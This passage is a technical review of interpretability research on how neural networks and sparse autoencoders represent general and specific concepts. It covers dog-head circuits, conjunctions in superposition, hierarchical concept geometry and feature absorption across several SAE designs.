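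A simple version of the last two steps shows what the inhibition does. If $l$ and $r$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, then

$$\text{left} = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r), \qquad \text{right} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l), \qquad \text{head} = \text{left} + \text{right} = |l - r| .$$

The "one or the other but not both" rule gives 1 for a head that faces left ($l = 1$, $r = 0$) and 0 for a jumble of dog parts that provides equal evidence for both directions. The real circuit only partly resembles this rule, because its inhibition is weaker and some connections bypass the two pathways.

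The weights also depend on position. The neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it should be. When the network merges left-facing and right-facing heads, it detects each in a region that extends from the centre in a different direction, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Its labels give the dog's breed but not the direction it faces. A network can therefore develop finer signals that its labels don't specify, as steps towards a coarser one. The merged neuron no longer signals the direction, so a later layer that needs it would have to get it from another neuron. Most of this account comes from reading the weights and looking at pictures that activate the neurons. Olah and colleagues left the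 more direct test, editing the weights, to a later article.

The same network contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A later layer can still recover "dog" as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. "Dog" and "dog nose" don't meet this condition because they often appear together. Sharing neurons this way also makes the weights harder to interpret, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

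In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to this network. One neuron responded to boundaries between objects, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE appeared to divide it into two latents with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. This is a small-scale version of the "dog" and "dog nose" problem, because the same neuron carries both a general signal and a more specific one.

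Another neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly divided into three latents: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a flaw of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. The third latent became weaker and the two single-curve latents became stronger, as we would expect if the layer represents two separate curves. The SAEs also found detectors for curve orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. They come from the first five layers, so they don't show how the dog-head neurons would divide.

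### How many conjunctions fit into one layer?

"Dog nose" is one of many conjunctions a network could use, along with "dog ear", "fox nose" and "wet nose". A set of 1,000 on-off features has 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one ReLU unit per pair would need that many neurons to compute them all.

Hänni and colleagues found a way to share neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so its output is positive when at least two features in its subset are present. The readout for "dog and nose" is the average over all neurons whose subsets contain both. If a picture shows only a dog and grass, this average stays near 0, because few of those neurons also read "grass". The method therefore depends on few features being present at a time.

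If each of the $m$ features arrives on its own input, the number of neurons needed for a fixed permitted error grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows as $\sqrt m$ times powers of $\log m$. Errors build up across several such layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce them, and the width then grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$.

However, the logarithmic factors are large. When each feature has its own input, the proof uses on the order of $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. With natural logarithms, no further constant and an error of 0.1, this is more than one neuron per pair for layers with fewer than about 400,000 features. The proof probably uses far more neurons than necessary, but it doesn't by itself show that a layer with a few thousand features can manage with fewer than one neuron per pair.

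Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit on how many conjunctions a network can compute. Suppose we must be able to make the network compute any list of $m'$ conjunctions by choosing its weights. Specifying such a list takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ conjunctions. Storing the same number of features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, as the bound by Garg and colleagues implies.

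The two results are compatible, even though computing all $m^2/2$ pairs with $\sqrt m$ neurons means that $n$ neurons compute about $n^4/2$ conjunctions. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, which takes almost no information to specify. The readout weights select "dog and nose" rather than "dog and grass", and the construction doesn't count those weights. A next layer that used all the pairs would have to store their readout weights.

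Do trained networks find these constructions? Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute every pair of 100 features with 1,000 neurons, with three features present at a time. It learned a different solution, in which every neuron reads every feature with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any one pair, the neurons therefore form four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their outputs are:

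| Features present | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the conjunction. Other features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. A layer that used this solution would have no single "dog nose" neuron. The network used it even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron.

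The solution broke down when about 10 or more of the 100 features were present, and the network began to use cruder solutions. In one of them, the output for a pair was about 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which only weakly resembles a conjunction.

Errors in such a layer can also come in groups, because many outputs share the same readings. If the reading for "dog" were wrong, for example, "dog nose", "dog ear" and "dog tail" could all be wrong together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a layer of threshold units, keeping the average number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability, because a rare failure can cause many errors at once.

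### The geometry of kinds

So far, the directions for a coarse signal and a finer one could be at any angle to each other. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that for kinds, such as "mammal" and "dog", the angle follows from what the directions do. A language model has a vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$ and predicts the next word with a probability proportional to $e^{\langle l, g(y)\rangle}$, where $l$ is a vector for the text so far. Adding the "animal" vector $a$ to $l$ should make animal words more likely without changing anything else, including which animal is most likely. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with $a$. Park and colleagues scale $a$ so that this product is $\langle a, a\rangle$.

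Now suppose, to simplify, that the vector $m$ for "mammal" is an average of the vectors of mammal words. Its product with $a$ is then also $\langle a, a\rangle$, and so

$$\langle a,\ m - a\rangle = 0 .$$

The parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues prove this under more general conditions, after a linear transformation that puts word vectors and text vectors in the same space.

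If "dog" is (1, 0), "poodle" could be (1, 0.8). The readout (1, 0) then gives 1 for both a poodle and a dog of no particular breed, so the next layer doesn't need the correction term of −0.75. The readout (0, 1.25) gives 1 for the poodle and 0 for the dog of no particular breed.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors from the language model Gemma 2B, using the hierarchy of nouns in the dictionary database WordNet. The published version (2025) adds tests on LLaMA-3 and covers over 900 concepts. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), parent and child vectors had an average cosine of about 0.72, while the parent vector and the difference between child and parent had an average cosine of about 0. The differences for siblings had an average cosine of −0.30, so they pointed partly away from each other. *Hierarchical Concept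 Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds the right angle between the parent and the difference into the design of an image classifier.

A right angle may not be surprising, though. The blog post *The geometry of feelings and nonsense* repeated the original analysis with lists of random words and found the same pattern. It also found that "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, rather than pointing in opposite directions as one would expect. The post's explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to right angles. In a comment, another researcher suspected that the linear transformation produces right angles by itself.

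The first explanation doesn't cover the parent-child test. If two unrelated vectors $m$ and $a$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between $m - a$ and $a$ is −0.71, not 0, because the difference contains all of $-a$. One of the paper's authors replied that pairing children with random parents did give nonzero cosines.

A second, more serious problem was that the words used to estimate "dog" are also among those used to estimate "mammal". When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors but kept this overlap, the right angles were still there. This happens, for example, when a parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors. The differences between the children and the parent then add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent average to zero for any set of words. Park and colleagues therefore estimated parents and children from separate words. The right angles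 then disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real ones, which is much better evidence.

The result may not extend far beyond single nouns. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) applied the test to mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "group", using a language model's activations on whole texts about them. The right angle was missing for these concepts. Their vectors reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy, but not which one includes the other. A probe could recover from the activations whether an object is an instance of a structure, so the activations contained information about inclusion that the averaged vectors missed.

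Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found the same geometry in word2vec, a much simpler method that derives vectors from how often words occur near each other. The geometry therefore doesn't require a network that reasons about categories. Words that are close in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. From this alone, they proved that the main directions of variation first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found the same order in Gemma's word vectors. So a right angle between "dog" and "poodle minus dog" makes the two easy to separate, but it is weak evidence that the network has a mechanism for categories.

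All these tests compare vectors of the same type, mostly within one layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a linear map from a child concept's vector in an earlier layer to its parent's vector in a later one. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this method also works for multi-word names, such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player".

### Is there a similar geometry for parts?

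The argument of Park and colleagues could apply to signals at a single patch, since a patch on a dog's nose is a kind of patch on a dog. The vector at the nose patch would then be the "dog" vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The studies of kinds described above didn't test this. The argument doesn't apply to "nose" and "dog" themselves, because a nose is not a kind of dog.

Proietti and Lenci used lists of objects and their parts to test whether language models have a general direction for "part of". They found that the parts of a given class of objects lie in a coherent subspace, but they found no general direction for the part-whole relation. A model may thus have a region for animal parts without having a single direction that leads both from "dog" to "dog nose" and from "car" to "wheel".

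Separating an object from its parts is difficult in vision transformers because a part's vector also contains information about other parts. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of all patches on one part of a bird and trained a linear readout to predict properties of that part or of another one. With the transformer DINOv3, the head vectors predicted wing properties almost as well as the wing vectors did, and vice versa.

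This could reflect correlations between the birds' parts, because a species with a black head may usually have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues tested this by comparing the result with a network that processes each part separately, without input from the rest of the bird. In that network, the wrong part can be informative only because of real correlations between parts. The gap between the right and wrong parts was much larger there, so the ordinary transformers had mixed information across the object.

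A readout at the dog's nose patch can therefore find "dog" easily, but one trained to report the colour of the nose might partly use the colour of the paws. Aniraj and colleagues train a system to keep parts separate, using a rule that resembles the geometry of kinds. They subtract the average over all parts of the object from each part's vector and push the remaining differences towards right angles to each other. The parts can still share what they have in common, such as the colour of a bird's plumage. This is one way a network could arrange parts, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks do the same.

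### The ImageNet hierarchy, layer by layer

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, followed general and specific categories through the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model. In every layer they trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the class token, a vector that summarises the whole picture. ImageNet's 1,000 categories come from WordNet, so for any set of categories there is a smallest WordNet group that contains them all. Olson and colleagues took the set $C$ of categories on which a latent is active, found this group and calculated

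$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of categories in } C}{\text{number of ImageNet categories in the group}} .$$

A latent that is active on every kind of bird and nothing else has a coverage of 1. One latent in layer 24 was active on 7 of the 59 kinds of bird in ImageNet and had a coverage of 0.119. Most other latents in that layer were active either on a single category or on many dissimilar ones. Latents with high coverage became more common in later layers. Layer 36 had 90 latents that were active on several categories and had a coverage of 1, including latents for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships.

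So general categories become easier to find in later layers, at least in the summary vector (the class token). One sentence in the paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, but the measurements show the opposite. The class token contains almost no usable information in the early layers because it hasn't yet collected any from the patches. The patches may contain signals for both "dog" and "poodle" earlier, so this result doesn't mean that the network recognizes "poodle" before "dog".

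The 90 latents are also less than 1% of the dictionary, and a coverage of 1 is easy to reach for a small group. The whale latent, for instance, only has to be active on orcas and grey whales. A comparison with a shuffled hierarchy would show how many such latents arise by chance, but Olson and colleagues don't report one. The study also covers only kinds, not parts. ImageNet has no category for a dog's nose, so a latent for noses would appear as a latent active on many different animals.

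### When nothing in training requires the separation

A network can separate "dog" from "dog nose", but training may not make it do so. Suppose that every training picture shows either no dog or a dog with its nose visible, and that the only label is "dog". In the two-vector example, the activation vector is then always (0, 0) or (1.6, 0.8). The readout (1, −0.75) gives the right answer, but so do the nose readout, (0, 1.25), and every other readout whose dot product with (1.6, 0.8) is 1.

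If training starts with weights of zero and reduces the squared error step by step, it ends at the shortest of these readouts, (0.5, 0.25). This readout gives 0.5 both for a dog seen from behind and for a nose without a dog. The network makes no mistakes in training, but it can't distinguish the two pictures that would show whether it has learned "dog" or "nose".

A few pictures of dogs from behind, labelled "dog", would change this. The readout must then give 1 for both (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), and the only readout that does so is (1, −0.75). It also gives 0 for a nose without a dog, even though the network has never seen one. But the example assumes that an earlier layer already represents the dog and the nose in two directions. A real network also learns its earlier layers, and if the dog and the nose always appear together, a single direction for "dog's face" would do just as well in training.

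A researcher could still find a "dog nose" signal in such a network. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all pairwise conjunctions of its inputs, provided that few inputs are active at once. If the earlier layers signal dark round patches and muzzle fur, a linear probe could therefore recover their conjunction from an untrained layer.

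## Can sparse dictionaries recover both general and specific concepts?

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find "dog nose" only if somebody thinks to look for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts without labels, but the size of its dictionary affects whether it finds "dog", "dog nose" or both.

The larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained often showed feature splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found that "starts with L" had split into one latent for a lowercase l and one for a capital L.

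Splitting of this kind does little harm if the specific latents are alternatives that cover every case, because a researcher can add them up to recover the general signal. However, the sparsity penalty discourages a large dictionary from containing both "animal" and "elephant" latents that are each active whenever they apply, which we might also want.

### Why a general latent goes silent

Suppose a layer represents "animal" by the direction $f_1$ and "elephant" by $f_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation vector is $f_1$ for a zebra and $f_1 + f_2$ for an elephant. Consider two dictionaries with two latents each. One contains $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the other contains $f_1$ and the merged direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$. Both can reconstruct both animals exactly, with these activations:

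| | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Elephant | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The faithful dictionary uses two latents on every elephant, while the merged one uses only one. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs show elephants, merging saves $p$ active latents per input on average. The SAE loss penalises the sum of the activations, not their number, and by that measure the saving is

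$$\lambda\,(2 - \sqrt 2)\,p \approx 0.59\,\lambda p .$$

Since the reconstructions are equally good, training favours the merged dictionary. Its "animal" latent is active on zebras, dogs and fish but not on elephants. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific "elephant" latent has absorbed the general "animal" direction.

The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the "animal" latent has encoder weights $f_1 - f_2$, its value is 1 for a zebra and 0 for an elephant, while its decoder direction is still $f_1$. A mismatch between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction could therefore help researchers detect absorption, though Chanin and colleagues note that it may have other causes.

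Absorption requires that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, as elephants are always animals. If some inputs contained $f_2$ without $f_1$, the merged dictionary could reconstruct them exactly only by subtracting "animal" from "elephant", and the ReLU rules out negative activations. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it merged two of the directions when one feature occurred only together with another. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

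There is also a gradual version. Suppose the vector is $a f_1 + e f_2$, where $a$ is the strength of the evidence for an animal and $e$, which is no larger than $a$, is the strength of the evidence for an elephant. The merged dictionary can reconstruct this only with

$$\text{animal} = a - e, \qquad \text{elephant} = \sqrt 2\, e .$$

As the elephant becomes clearer, the "animal" latent weakens, even if the evidence for an animal stays the same.

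### The word that doesn't start with S

To look for absorption in a real network, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word. They recorded its activations at the word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. In SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the same model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they then found the latent closest to each probe. None of these SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. In the sparser SAEs, the letter latents were rarely active on words that began with a different letter, but they missed many words that began with the right one. In the less sparse SAEs, the letter latents missed few of the right words but were often active on wrong ones.

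One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. It was active on most such words but not on "short". Another latent was active on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent is on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent does on those words.

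The model relied on this contribution. Zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent did. Chanin and colleagues repeated the test after removing the part of the latent's direction that points along the probe, and the effect disappeared.

They then measured how common such cases are. They counted an absorption when every letter latent was silent on a word, the probe still classified the word correctly, and a single other latent with some of the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is

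$$\frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The rate was above zero in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. The problem also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. So a bigger dictionary finds more specific concepts but represents general ones less reliably.

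These rates are probably too low. The count leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words where the letter latent is weakened but still active. It also can't cover layers after the 17th, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the word have little effect.

### Dictionaries that must work at several sizes

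A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest. If $M$ is a list of sizes, the reconstruction error becomes

$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert h - c - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. In a version that Grandien and colleagues tested, the sizes are 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144.

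Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "elephant". On an elephant, its squared error is 1 if "animal" is active, because it misses only $f_2$, and 2 if "animal" is inactive, because it misses both directions. The extra error is larger than the $0.59\lambda$ saved by merging as long as $\lambda$ is below about 1.7. "Animal" therefore stays active on elephants, and a later latent only has to add $f_2$.

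However, the small dictionary's "animal" latent leans towards whichever animals are common in the training data, like the "dog" direction that leaned towards poodles. For example, if a fraction $q$ of all animals are elephants, the single direction that reconstructs animals best is $f_1 + q f_2$.

A different Matryoshka design keeps one dictionary but nests the limits on how many latents can be active. The SAE reconstructs the vector with its 64 most active latents, then with 128, and so on up to all of them. Under the looser limits, using two latents on an elephant adds no penalty, so there is less pressure to merge them. However, the strictest limit has the largest weight in training and still encourages merging.

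### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the encoder with a loop called matching pursuit. It starts with the remainder $r = h$. At each step, it selects the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the remainder and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$j = \arg\max_i\, \langle d_i, r\rangle, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \langle d_j, r\rangle\, d_j .$$

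After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just chosen. If the loop picks "animal" for an elephant, the remainder for the next step is exactly $f_2$. This fits the right angles that Park and colleagues predicted for kinds.

Costa and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial tree of concepts, varying how similar the siblings were. They report that only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both the similarities between siblings and the separation between levels, while ordinary SAEs and a Matryoshka SAE did not. Because each step of the loop reduces the error, a user can also decide after training how many latents to use for an input.

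But the loop doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains the merged direction, its inner product with an elephant's vector is 1.41, compared with 1 for "animal". The loop picks the merged direction first, which leaves no residual for "animal". The loop can separate general concepts from specific ones only if training has already found separate directions for them.

Bricken and colleagues had a different reservation, that iterative methods might recover features the network itself cannot access. The network's next layer applies only one set of weights and a nonlinearity. Costa and colleagues see this as an advantage of iterative methods and argue that some meaningful features are not linearly accessible. But the reservation still matters to a researcher who wants to know which signals the later layers use.

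### Parents and children by design

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the hierarchy into the SAE. A top-level SAE represents general concepts, and each of its latents has its own small expert SAE. Each expert works in a low-dimensional space and adds a refinement to its parent latent's vector, but only when the parent is active. Skipping the experts whose parents are inactive saves a great deal of computation.

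In this design, a child can't replace its own parent, because switching the parent off switches the child off too. However, the design doesn't force "elephant" to be a child of "animal". Training could instead give "elephant" a top-level latent that includes $f_1$, and "animal" could then stay inactive on elephants, as before. Grandien and colleagues also mention a February 2026 design by Luo and colleagues that trains several SAEs and uses structural constraints to learn how their latents are related.

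### Which dictionaries form a meaningful hierarchy?

The designers of these SAEs each used their own tests, so Grandien and colleagues compared six designs on the same data. They trained SAEs with about 6,100 latents on activations from three networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and the image side of Gemma 4 E2B), with 64 latents active at a time. They set seven requirements for a hierarchy:

- People can understand what each latent represents.
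- A child is more specific than its parent.
- The children of one parent resemble each other.
- When a child is active, so is its parent.
- When both are active, the parent is usually at least as active as the child.
- When a parent is active, at least one of its children often is too.
- A parent's activation rises with the activations of its children.

Most SAEs don't specify which latents are parents and which are children. Grandien and colleagues therefore linked two latents when the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. This rule leaves out pairs with severe absorption before the scoring begins, so a good score for "an active child has an active parent" proves little. The size of the resulting hierarchy is more informative. These are the results for CLIP:

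| SAE | Variance not reconstructed | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 |
| Separate groups of latents | 13.6% | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in parents and children | 11.5% | 6,137 | 0 |

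Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but produced no hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues suspect that latents with similar directions are rarely active together, because selecting one removes what the other would have explained. Another measure of similarity did give a hierarchy, but children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of pairs. These findings are compatible with the results on the artificial tree, where Costa and colleagues compared the directions of latents, not how often they were active together. A dictionary with well-arranged directions can still be poor at producing both a "dog" and a "poodle" signal for the same picture.

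About a third of the ordinary SAE's latents formed a hierarchy in which children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But a parent was often active without any of its children, and the activation strengths of parents and children matched poorly. Dividing the latents into groups with separate sparsity penalties did not improve the results.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes reduced absorption, but it learned mostly general concepts, and its children were no more specific than expected by chance. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had the best overall pattern of joint activity and was the only one to form a hierarchy with many levels. In one branch, "birds" contains "chicken", which contains roosters and hens. However, about 1,700 of the hierarchy's 3,341 latents were active together with their closest sibling in more than half of the cases where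 either was active, so about half of the hierarchy may consist of near duplicates.

The SAE with built-in parents and children has a complete hierarchy because it forces them to be active together, but the links between them had little meaning. The parents were usually more specific than the children, because many children didn't represent any coherent concept. For instance, one parent was active on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no visible connection to either.

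Every SAE that produced a hierarchy showed gradual absorption, with many families in which the parent's activation fell as its children's activations rose, as in the formula $a - e$. None of the six designs met all seven requirements, and the results were similar for the three networks, so the cause is probably how the SAEs are trained. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

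The scores treat a latent as more specific when the images that activate it are more similar, but they measure similarity with a network rather than human judgments. Grandien and colleagues checked this method on ImageNet's own hierarchy, and the scores ranked the child category as more specific than its parent in 94% of links. This supports the measure for ordinary categories, but human judgments may still differ for more unusual latents.

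### Splitting one chosen concept

Often a researcher already has a reliable signal for a general concept and only wants to divide it into more specific ones. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) divide the signals in a concept embedding model. This classifier learns from labelled pictures to compute a vector for each concept in a list, then classifies each picture using only these vectors. Since the vector for "contains vegetables" has many entries, it can also hold information about which vegetables the picture contains.

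Their method, concept splitting, first collects this vector from all the pictures in which the model detects vegetables. It then trains an SAE on these vectors, and each latent becomes a candidate sub-concept, such as "contains onions". A separate SAE finds candidate sub-concepts in the same way for pictures without vegetables. Finally, they label the training pictures with the sub-concepts and train a new model to predict both the original concepts and the sub-concepts.

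This largely avoids absorption of the general concept. If every vector in the collection contains the "vegetables" direction, the constant $c$ in the SAE's decoder can represent it, so the latents only need to represent what varies. Even if a latent absorbed part of that direction, the "vegetables" signal would still come from the original labels.

Hill and colleagues held back a list of labelled sub-concepts and checked whether their method had found them. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was between 0.85 and 0.93 on five data sets, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for a model with the same design but without the discovered labels. However, the averages include only sub-concepts that matched one on the list with a score above 0.7, so they don't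 show how many of the other latents were meaningless.

Hill and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, named the sub-concepts automatically, and asked 20 participants to judge the results. Participants agreed that a sub-concept was an example of its parent in 61% of cases, compared with 4% for random words, and said that the two were the same in another 7%. They judged that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random pictures. The method clearly finds related concepts, but 39% of its picture labels looked wrong to participants, either because the latent was unclear or because its automatic name was poor.

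The new model lets a user correct its concepts. Confirming "contains onions" also sets "contains vegetables" to true. Such corrections raised accuracy in many cases, though for some sub-concepts they had no effect or lowered it slightly. The model estimates the probability of the general concept as

$$\hat p = \tfrac12\left(\hat p^{+} + 1 - \hat p^{-}\right),$$

where $\hat p^{+}$ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies vegetables and $\hat p^{-}$ that of the likeliest one that excludes them. This works badly if the sub-concepts don't cover every case. If the only vegetable is a leek and no sub-concept covers leeks, both probabilities could be 0, and the model would put the chance of vegetables at 50%.

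Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, replaced this rule with a direct estimate from the concept's own vectors. They also added a level, using an SAE with built-in parents and children to divide "apple" into variants such as "red apple". On rendered kitchen scenes, sub-concepts scored 0.80 on average and their variants 0.79. This type of SAE may work better here than in Grandien and colleagues' comparison because each vector already concerns a single concept. However, the tests also differ, and this one again covers only matched concepts.

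Splitting costs the classifiers little accuracy:

| Data set | Original model | One discovered level | Two discovered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Simple shapes | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Bird species | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Kitchens with ingredient variants | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 79% | 78% | not tested |

### Splitting a classifier's features by class

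*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) starts from features that are coarse because many classes share them. Its image classifier assigns at most five features to each class and adds them up to get the class's score. It has fewer features than classes, and on ImageNet about 100 classes share each feature on average. In a network that classifies bird species, gulls and sparrows share one feature, so a picture of a gull also raises the sparrows' scores.

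To split a feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues collect the correctly classified training pictures of its classes. For each picture, they record how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active. They then combine these measurements into one number per picture, choosing the combination that best separates the classes. If the numbers form several clusters, each cluster becomes a concept. A class belongs to every concept that contains a large enough share of its pictures. For example, the parakeet auklet, a seabird, belongs to both concepts of a feature that mainly separates white seabirds from sparrows.

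For a new picture, the method finds the highest-scoring class among those the feature contributes to. Only concepts that include this class stay active. In a picture of a gull, for example, the "sparrow" concept is inactive, so the feature no longer raises the scores of the sparrow classes. The class with the highest score overall keeps all its contributions, so the network's top prediction and accuracy do not change.

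The benefit appears when the network has to list several possible classes. A procedure called conformal prediction makes the list just long enough to include the right class at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88% on ImageNet, the lists after splitting were 66% as long as before. The network's probability for the right class hardly changed. On a Swin transformer, which doesn't use ReLUs, splitting shortened the lists under one version of the procedure but not under another, and it lowered the network's probabilities for the right classes.

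A simpler method can achieve much of the gain. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried grouping similar classes and splitting the features along these groups. For bird species, this lowered their main measure of list length from 2.75 to 2.00, close to the full method's 1.97. But on ImageNet, only the full method improved the results under both versions of the procedure.

In another test, they trained the classifier on birds and cars together, which produced features shared by both. The method separated the bird classes from the car classes perfectly in three networks. This is a good check that the clusters reflect real differences, but it is easier than finding "bird" and "car" without labels, because the method uses the class labels and every class contains only birds or only cars.

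The number of concepts it finds is less certain. It reports 2.6 concepts per feature for birds and 4.9 for ImageNet, but other common rules for choosing the number of clusters gave 2.5 to 3.4 for birds, with nearly the same performance.

### Do these results apply to parts?

Most of this evidence concerns kinds, such as roosters and chickens. But absorption can also involve parts, because it depends on which concept implies which. The letter S is part of the word "short", and the word always contains the letter, so the latent for S did not activate on that word. Similarly, in an SAE trained on vectors for whole pictures, a "nose" latent could fail to activate on dogs if nearly every photograph of a dog shows its nose. If each patch has its own vector, the "dog" latent could instead fail to activate on a dog's nose, because a patch there always belongs to a dog. The experiments above tested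 neither of these image cases.

In pictures, implications between parts and wholes are rarely perfect, since a rubber nose can appear without a dog. If $f_1$ now stands for "dog" and $f_2$ for "nose", we can compare the faithful and merged dictionaries again with $\lambda = 0.1$. Merging lowers the loss by about 0.056 on a dog with a visible nose, but raises it by about 0.47 on a nose without a dog, because the merged direction reconstructs the nose badly. Merging therefore lowers the average loss if there are more than about eight noses on dogs for every nose alone. Adding a few pictures of separate noses to the SAE's training data could prevent the absorption, though a larger dictionary might store both "nose" and the merged direction.

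The comparison by Grandien and colleagues can't show how well SAEs handle parts, because it links latents by how often they are active together. In their example, the "chicken" latent has children for roosters and hens but also one for eggs, even though an egg is not a kind of chicken. Their CLIP and DINOv2 vectors also describe whole pictures rather than individual patches.

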